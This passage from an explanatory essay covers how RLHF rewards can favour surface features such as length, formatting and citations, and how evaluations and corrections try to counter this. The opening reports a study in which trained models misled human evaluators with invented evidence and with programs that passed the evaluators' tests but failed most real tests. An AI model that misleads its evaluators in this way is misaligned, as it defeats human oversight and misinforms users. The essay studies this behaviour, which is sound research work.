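
The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests when checking the trained model's programs. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the result isn't explained by a few gullible people.

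Before training, the reading model's arguments for a wrong answer were often so poor that they supported the other answer. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, its answer included what looked like quotations with figures in billions of dollars, and an evaluator cited those figures as a reason to agree. The programming model's wrong programs became harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on the tests they wrote themselves. One of these programs passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the tests in the dataset. The model's attempt at the same problem before training passed 58.3 per cent of the dataset's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

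### Missing passages

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind this study and found what they consider major bugs.

During training on the reading task, the code cut passages to roughly a tenth of their average length. GPT-4o compared the short and full versions and judged that 86 to 89 per cent of the short ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw only the question, the two options and the argument, so it couldn't recognise the right answer. The model in training usually couldn't find it either, which left almost nothing to improve except how convincing the argument sounded. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found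 hard to read.

Chandna and colleagues then reran one of the three experiments, the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes. Using the original code, they reproduced the original result, in which reward rose while accuracy fell. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent.

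They also removed the full passages again while keeping the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So most of the gain in accuracy came from the full passages, but the earlier decline evidently also depended on the older model or its prompts.

The rerun had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing. It also did not repeat two of the three experiments. Chandna and colleagues accept that training for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that the original study shows ordinary RLHF doing so.

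The original researchers replied that the weak reward was deliberate. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long passage either, and that training software commonly cuts long inputs. Their paper explains neither choice, although a table in its appendix lists one reward model's inputs without the passage.

The human measurements are still valid despite this criticism, because the evaluators did approve many more wrong answers from the trained models. But for the reading task, the study does not show that standard RLHF has this effect, or how large the effect would be in ordinary training. The study is better understood as a test of what happens when the reward contains almost no information about correctness. A reward model trained on the votes of people who couldn't check the WD-40 answers would produce a similarly uninformative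 reward.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, where the weak reward was an openly stated part of the design. Chandna and colleagues wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of that result. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded models only for correct answers or programs, correctness improved and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less.

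### What if the answers were the same length?

The simplest place to correct for a surface feature is the evaluation. Style control does this for human votes, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does it for an automatic judge. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The correction estimates what the model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

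They fit this formula to the judge's choices, where m is the model, b the baseline and x the instruction:

P(m preferred to b) = logistic(θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d / sd) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x)

The logistic function comes from the Bradley–Terry model. The θ terms represent overall quality, d is the difference in length, and sd is its standard deviation. The coefficient φ, fitted separately for each model, measures how much length affects the judge. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

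Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × tanh(1), or about 0.61, and the model wins 65 per cent of the time. Setting the length term to zero lowers its win rate to 50 per cent.

Before the correction, one GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent depending on whether it was told to be concise or detailed. After the correction, the range narrowed to between 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. A developer might still cheat by shortening the answers that its model does badly on, so that the regression attributes the losses to length. The correction limits this by discouraging large values of φ.

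The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models to compare, the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation means that the judge ranks models more as Chatbot Arena's voters do. Those voters also favour longer answers, so it doesn't show that the judge has become better at recognising correct answers. The correction doesn't change models already trained on uncorrected scores.

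### Correcting the reward model

The mild preference for bold text in Zhang and colleagues' results showed that deleting the offending data is not enough to correct a reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues added data instead. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept that answer as the loser. Training on many such pairs teaches the reward model that adding the feature doesn't make the worse answer the better one.

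Disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For structure, where the reward models had already matched people well, it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent, and it also rose for flattery. The new pairs always counted against the feature, even where people had good reason to like it.

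Other methods add a penalty during training. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, train a reward model to maximise

I(preference; request and answers) − λ × I(preference; feature)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. The first term rewards the model for using the text to predict which answer people prefer, and the second penalises predictions that depend on the feature. Unlike a simple correlation, mutual information also captures curved relationships, such as a liking for answers that are neither short nor very long. The developer still has to name the feature in advance.

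Editing an existing reward model takes fewer resources than training a new one. The method in *One Bias After Another* compares the model's internal activity on wordy and concise versions of the same answers, then removes the average difference. This worked well for biases related to length, hedging and the position of an answer. It did not work for flattery or for a bias toward particular language models' writing styles, which the reward model does not seem to represent as simply.

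### Answers that deserved their length

The same paper shows how far correction for length can overshoot. The researchers compared wrong solutions to school mathematics problems, about 180 words long, with correct ones that were either about as long or stretched to nearly 480 words. An older reward model gave higher scores to the stretched solutions. Several of the newest models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, more often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

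Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured this trade-off for several corrections. Their benchmark has an easy part, in which the better answer has the more polished style, a hard part, in which the worse answer does, and a third part, in which the styles match. The overall score includes all three. The figures are for a reward model called FsfairX.

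| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Shinoda and colleagues' method | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression left overall accuracy unchanged but reversed the pattern of errors, so the model now did badly when the better answer was also the more polished one. Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which holds fewer than 2 per cent of the model's internal units at typical values, avoided this reversal but had very little effect on this reward model. On another benchmark, both length corrections raised FsfairX's overall accuracy by about three points, so a correction can be worthwhile even if it penalises some good long answers.

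Balancing the training data has a similar drawback. When Singhal and colleagues arranged the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, close to guessing. Raters may have had good reason to want fuller answers, or the model may have learned mostly to favour length. As with Chatbot Arena, we can't tell which from the votes alone.

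### When the pressure moves elsewhere

Even a correction that removes exactly the intended feature may not improve the assistant. Surface features tend to occur together, so an assistant that can no longer raise its score through one may do so through another. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was trained on scores from a recent reward model, minus a penalty for each token. At the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, with AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, and accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same throughout.

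The assistant probably dropped hedges because they take up words, which the penalty discouraged, and because reward models already score them low. Accuracy may have fallen simply because a shorter answer leaves less room to work something out. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, a developer who checked only length would have reported a success.

Developers usually test a correction on a fixed collection of answers, where they can easily confirm that length no longer predicts the score. The assistant then trains on the new scores and writes answers unlike those in the collection. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or went too far, even if the test includes the true quality of every answer. They prove this by constructing four starting models with identical test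 results but different training outcomes.

One published correction cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole benchmark. After the correction, however, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers among those to the same request. RLHF often works by comparing answers to the same request, so the overall figure did not show the preference that would matter in training.

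Lamparth and colleagues found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough to rule out substitution. The corrections may still have worked, since twelve of the works showed that the trained assistant had improved, but those twelve didn't track what else had changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training at least two different starting models on the corrected scores and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery alongside correctness.

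Newer methods correct several features together. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts only the last step of the reward model, which turns its internal representation into a score. For each new collection of answers, the method estimates which features affect the scores most and reduces their effect, without needing to know which answers people preferred. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three benchmarks that focus on such biases. Assistants trained on the edited scores were less wordy and flattered users less, according to a Claude model acting as judge. Their overall quality was about the same as before.

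### What the votes never contained

A perfect correction for length would still leave the question of what the remaining score measures. Take the earlier example in which one rater in five checks the answers and the others choose the longer one 70 per cent of the time. The correct answer wins 76 per cent of votes when it is longer and 44 per cent when it is shorter. If c is the advantage of being correct and g the advantage of being longer, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

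c + g = ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.15
c − g = ln(0.44/0.56) = −0.24

so c is 0.46 and g is 0.70. Removing g leaves the correct answer 0.46 ahead in every pair, whatever its length. The correction has done something valuable here, because the wrong answer used to come out ahead whenever it was longer.

The remaining advantage comes entirely from the raters who checked. If nobody had checked, the correct answer would have won 70 per cent of votes when longer and 30 per cent when shorter. In that case c would be 0 and g would be 0.85, and removing g would leave the two answers with equal scores.

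Reward models don't learn everything from raters. A reward model starts as a language model trained on a large amount of text, so it may be able to detect false claims that the raters missed. Shinoda and colleagues give an example with two answers about why leaves change colour in autumn. The longer one uses bold text and invents a special "autumn hormone", while the shorter one is correct. FsfairX originally scored the false answer higher by 0.016. After the correction suppressed the effect of style, it scored the correct answer higher by 0.063, a slight preference that style had hidden.

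Correction can therefore bring out what a reward model has already learned, which may be a lot for common questions. But votes cast without checking don't train the model to use that knowledge in its scores, and they can't fill the gaps in it. The votes may also reflect a preference for confident wording, which correcting for length doesn't remove. In the WD-40 example, removing all length bias would stop the model from scoring the long answer higher for its length. The model would score the short answer higher for being correct only if enough raters had looked up the remedy, or if it had learned about the remedy from another source.

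## Making answers easier to check with sources, smaller claims and expert raters

Few raters will look up WD-40 if they have to find a trustworthy page themselves, but more might check an answer that includes its evidence. In *WebGPT* (2021), raters could consult web documents when they compared answers. In 2022, DeepMind's GopherCite quoted its sources word for word, so a rater could compare a claim with the quoted sentence. Search assessors do something similar when they compare a newspaper article with a topic.

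### Supported by the source

If Answer B cited the Versus Arthritis forum post that recommends WD-40, a rater who opened the post would find that it supports the answer, even though the answer is wrong. Answer A is correct but cites no source.

TREC has measured support since 2024 in its track on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which systems search a collection of web passages and write an answer that cites them. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the procedure. An assessor reads one sentence of an answer and the first passage it cites, and decides whether the passage supports all of the sentence (1 point), part of it (0.5) or none of it (0). A sentence without a citation gets 0 automatically. The points give two scores:

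weighted precision = points / citations judged
weighted recall = points / sentences in the answer

Suppose Answer A has two sentences. The first cites Pharmacist's Letter, which fully supports it, and the second cites nothing. Its precision is 1/1 and its recall is 1/2. Answer B has eight sentences, all citing the forum post, which fully supports four of them, partly supports two and doesn't support the other two. B scores 5/8, or 0.63, on both measures, so its recall is higher than A's. The organisers treat the cited passages as the ground truth and don't claim to measure whether the answers are true.

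Systems can also get full support for their statements by saying very little. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a question about the place of sport in society. The sentence with full support says that the subject is "multi-faceted" and lists four aspects that the question had already named. A more specific sentence, about Jackie Robinson and present-day racial inequality, got only partial support.

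Even checking a sentence against a passage goes wrong quite often. NIST's assessors and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage across 22 topics, and agreed on 56 per cent of them. The assessors found no support in 35 per cent of the pairs and GPT-4o in 18 per cent. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o in 51 per cent of cases and with the original assessor in 31 per cent. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors had missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One sentence said that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, and an assessor marked it as unsupported although the passage gave both ages.

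These figures come from a single extra judge who saw only disputed cases, so they aren't error rates. The assessors' scores and GPT-4o's also ranked the systems fairly similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. But some assessors marked sentences as fully supported when the passage offered no support, and the researchers suspect that they relied on what they already believed about the subject. That mistake matters more for a question like the WD-40 one, where a rater who assumes that oil loosens joints could make it too.

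### Citations that nobody opens

TREC pays its assessors to read the cited passages, but people who vote on public sites can skip them. Voters who skip them can judge a citation only by its appearance.

Search Arena is the part of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analysed about 12,000 votes that the site collected over seven weeks in spring 2025. They added the number of citations to the site's Bradley–Terry regression and got a positive coefficient (0.209), so voters tended to prefer the answer with more citations.

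They then tested whether citation quality mattered. For about 780 conversations, they downloaded the cited pages and used a Gemini model to split each answer into claims and label each claim as supported by, contradicted by or unrelated to the page it cited. The number of supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29, and the number of irrelevant ones had a coefficient of 0.27. If one unit is a typical difference between two answers, as assumed earlier for Chatbot Arena, a typical lead in either kind of citation raises an otherwise evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50 to about 57 per cent. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

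Many voters probably noticed the links but didn't open them. This fits the finding that the number of citations mattered most for requests for analysis and had no significant effect for requests for guidance, such as help with debugging. A user with a broken program can try the suggested fix, so they have less need to judge the answer by its links.

Both coefficients may also partly reflect length or coverage, because a longer answer has room for more citations of both kinds. Citations can also be a sign of better research. One of Perplexity's models won 63.9 per cent of its comparisons when it took in more search results and 57.6 per cent when it took in fewer. Some of the "irrelevant" pages covered a related subject, or something close to a claim that the model had overstated, and a voter might still have found them useful. Contradictions may have shown no effect only because there were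 too few of them to measure one.

On SciArena, where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, Zhao and colleagues got a different result. They had OpenAI's o4-mini label the citations in 3,000 votes:

| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| Supporting citations | 0.29 | 0.155 |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.27 | −0.154 (combined with contradicting) |
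| Contradicting citations | Not significant | −0.154 (combined with irrelevant) |

Expertise could explain this. The voters in SciArena's first phase were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training. A researcher who sees a familiar author and year after a claim may know what that paper found without opening it, whereas most people who see a link to an unfamiliar web page don't know what it says.

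The design of the sites may matter as much. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved passages (up to 30), so an answer with more citations hasn't necessarily drawn on more research. On Search Arena, each model does its own searching. SciArena's negative coefficient also combines contradictory citations with irrelevant ones. It could be negative even if researchers penalized only the contradictory ones, so it doesn't show that they minded irrelevant citations. Separating these explanations would require showing both groups the same answers with good and bad citations swapped in.

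Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, went back to 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons and separated the number of citations from their variety. They measured variety by entropy:

variety = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of an answer's citations that go to a given source. Ten citations to ten different papers score 3.3, and ten citations to the same paper score 0. A lead of one standard deviation in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while the same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

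This doesn't necessarily contradict the small positive coefficient that Zhao and colleagues found for the number of citations, because the two regressions control for different things. When variety is held fixed, additional citations mostly repeat sources already used in the answer, which readers may find tiresome. Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. They did not check whether the citations supported the claims, so their results can't resolve the difference between SciArena and Search Arena.

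They did test language models as judges, using a second dataset, ResearchQA. They damaged an answer's reference list but left the answer's text unchanged. Wrong years or scrambled titles lowered the four judges' preference for the answer by 6 to 20 percentage points. Attaching the titles to the wrong web addresses lowered it by only 2 to 4 points, although that would do the most harm to a reader who wanted to check the sources. The judges couldn't open the links, so they could react only to how the list looked.

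In the earlier model, one rater in five checked the answers and 70 per cent of the others chose the longer, wrong answer, so the correct answer got 44 per cent of the votes. Suppose that attached sources make checking easier and 35 per cent of raters now check. The correct answer's share rises to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.3, or 54.5 per cent. But if the wrong answer has the longer reference list, and 80 per cent of those who don't check now choose it, the share falls to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2, or 48 per cent. These figures assume that everyone who checks reaches the right conclusion, which they won't if they check Answer B against the forum post.

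### A list of facts to look for

Sources don't help a rater notice a missing warning, but a list of what the answer should contain does.

In 2003, TREC began using such lists, whose items it calls nuggets, to evaluate answers to questions that called for a definition. Voorhees originally defined a nugget as any fact that an assessor can mark as either present in an answer or missing from it, according to *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024). Assessors also label each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.

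For the WD-40 question, a list based on the facts in Pharmacist's Letter and on WD-40's website might look like this:

| Nugget | Importance | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no good evidence that WD-40 helps arthritis | Vital | Yes | No |
| The solvents can irritate the skin | Vital | Yes | Partly |
| Some people reportedly developed pneumonia after inhaling the mist | Vital | No | No |
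| WD-40's own website answers "no" | Okay | No | No |

Answer B gets "partly" for skin irritation because it suggests a patch test, which hints at the risk. The main score in the 2024 RAG track counts only vital nuggets that an answer fully contains:

score = vital nuggets fully present / all vital nuggets

A scores 2/3 and B scores 0. A rater who has never heard of the remedy could fill in the last two columns in a minute or two. B gets no credit for its length, sympathy or numbered steps. The list also shows what A left out, which a rater could not see just by comparing the two answers.

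However, the score has a large gap because it measures only how many of the listed facts an answer includes, as Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) make clear in *The Great Nugget Recall*. If B's author added the three missing facts in a final paragraph but kept the instructions for rubbing in the oil, B would score 3/3.

An older version of the method also penalised unwanted content. NIST's *BOLT IR task, phase 1 Evaluation guidelines* (2012) describe an evaluation in which systems answered questions from online forums in short bullet points, each with a citation. Assessors matched the points to a list of expected facts, checked that at least one cited post supported each point, and counted repetition as an error. One example asks what help other countries sent to Japan after the 2011 earthquake. Two points about American aid count once because they match the same item on the list. "Thousands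 of countries are helping" counts as irrelevant because it matches no item. The guidelines also describe it as factually incorrect, but the assessor doesn't need to know that to reject it.

Under these rules, padding lowers the score. A correct and useful fact that is missing from the list also lowers it, unless the assessor notices the fact's value and adds it to the list, as NIST allowed.

### Where the list comes from

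Someone still has to establish that the nuggets are true, because assessors in the RAG track draw them from passages they have judged relevant to the question, and a relevant passage can be wrong. If most of the relevant passages about WD-40 came from forums that recommend it, "WD-40 loosens stiff joints" could be listed as a vital nugget, and Answer B would get credit for saying so. TREC's health track avoided this by comparing each page's position with an answer the organisers had settled beforehand.

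Pradeep and colleagues found that assessors took about two and a half hours per topic to write a list of nuggets themselves, and about an hour to edit a draft by GPT-4o. Both kinds of list averaged about 14 nuggets, of which about 60 per cent were vital.

GPT-4o can also write the list and match it to the answers without human help. The resulting ranking of systems had a tau of 0.887 with the ranking from edited lists and manual matching, and 0.727 with the ranking from fully manual work, though the second comparison had only 20 topics. Agreement was much weaker on individual topics, where the average tau with edited lists and manual matching was 0.490 for the main score. That average rose to 0.662 when assessors edited the lists and GPT-4o did only the matching.

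This suggests that matching is easier to automate than deciding what an answer should contain. It also means that an automatic score may be good enough to compare two systems over many questions but not to train an assistant on single answers, where each error directly affects the reward. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better at both steps.

### What specialists add

A pharmacist comparing the two WD-40 answers might not need a source or a list, because specialists can recognise false claims, notice omissions and judge whether a source is trustworthy. SciArena gives some idea of how consistent specialists are. Zhao and colleagues had a second researcher from a closely related field judge 400 of the comparisons. The two votes matched 82 per cent of the time, ranging from 78 per cent in the humanities and social sciences to 87 per cent in healthcare. Researchers who judged their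 own comparisons again after at least two weeks gave the same vote 94 per cent of the time.

That is higher than most agreement figures for ordinary raters, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. But two researchers trained in the same field may share a mistaken belief or a preference for the same kind of answer.

Expertise also declines quickly outside a person's own field. Three members of the SciArena team reviewed 150 votes from the wider research community and couldn't judge 17 of them because they didn't know the subject. Of the other 133, they considered 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. The reviewers were researchers themselves, and people who ask this kind of question often do so because they know less than the reviewers did.

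Language models are cheaper, but those Zhao and colleagues tested were poor substitutes. The best, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, picked the same answer as the researchers in 65.1 per cent of 2,000 comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Current models may come closer. A model that matched the votes perfectly would also reproduce the researchers' mistakes.

Specialists can instead write down what they know once, as a rubric, and leave others to apply it. In OpenAI's HealthBench, doctors write criteria for each medical conversation, with points to add or deduct, and a language model checks each answer against them. A nugget list is a simple rubric based on documents instead of a specialist's knowledge. Deductions would also keep the extended Answer B from scoring 3/3, as long as the doctor thought to list "recommends applying WD-40 to the skin" as a mistake. Rubrics could help human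 raters too, by supplying the facts that Wu and Aji's crowdworkers lacked when they rated accuracy separately.

Whether a rubric is worth the time depends on how often a developer can reuse it. At two and a half hours each, writing rubrics for the 33,000 or so requests that InstructGPT's raters ranked would take 82,500 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. Editing drafts instead, at an hour each, would take about 18 years. But one rubric can score every answer that an assistant writes to the same request during training, while a rater's vote covers only two answers. Xu and colleagues' experts made two to four comparisons an hour. A specialist's hour is better spent on a rubric if many people ask the question, such as whether to put ice on a burn, but it may not be if one person asks the question once, about their own medical history.

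### Rewards from tests and proofs

For some tasks, a developer can replace the rater with a program that runs an assistant's code against a set of tests, or verifies each step of a formal proof, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A confident tone or a well-formatted explanation then doesn't affect the reward. But the check may not match what the user wanted. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model's programs based on only the two simplest tests, its wrong programs became better at getting past human evaluators. A proof checker can establish that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to read the theorem and decide whether it expresses the original question. No program can check the WD-40 answers this way, and the nearest equivalent would be a clinical trial.

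### What stays unchecked

The methods miss different errors, which the WD-40 answers make easy to compare:

| What the rater has | An error the rater can now catch | An error that still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The cited passages | A claim that the source doesn't make | A false claim that the forum post does make |
| A list of vital facts | A missing warning about inhaling the mist | A harmful instruction added to a complete answer |
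| Specialist knowledge | Bad advice with a source that seems to support it | A mistake that other specialists share, or one outside the specialist's field |

The first two checks cover more together than either does alone, because the list catches the missing warning and a comparison with Pharmacist's Letter catches the invented instruction. But both fail if the list and the answer are both based on the forum post. Somebody has to decide that Pharmacist's Letter is the better authority on what petroleum distillates do to skin, and a rater can't learn that from the answers or the citations.
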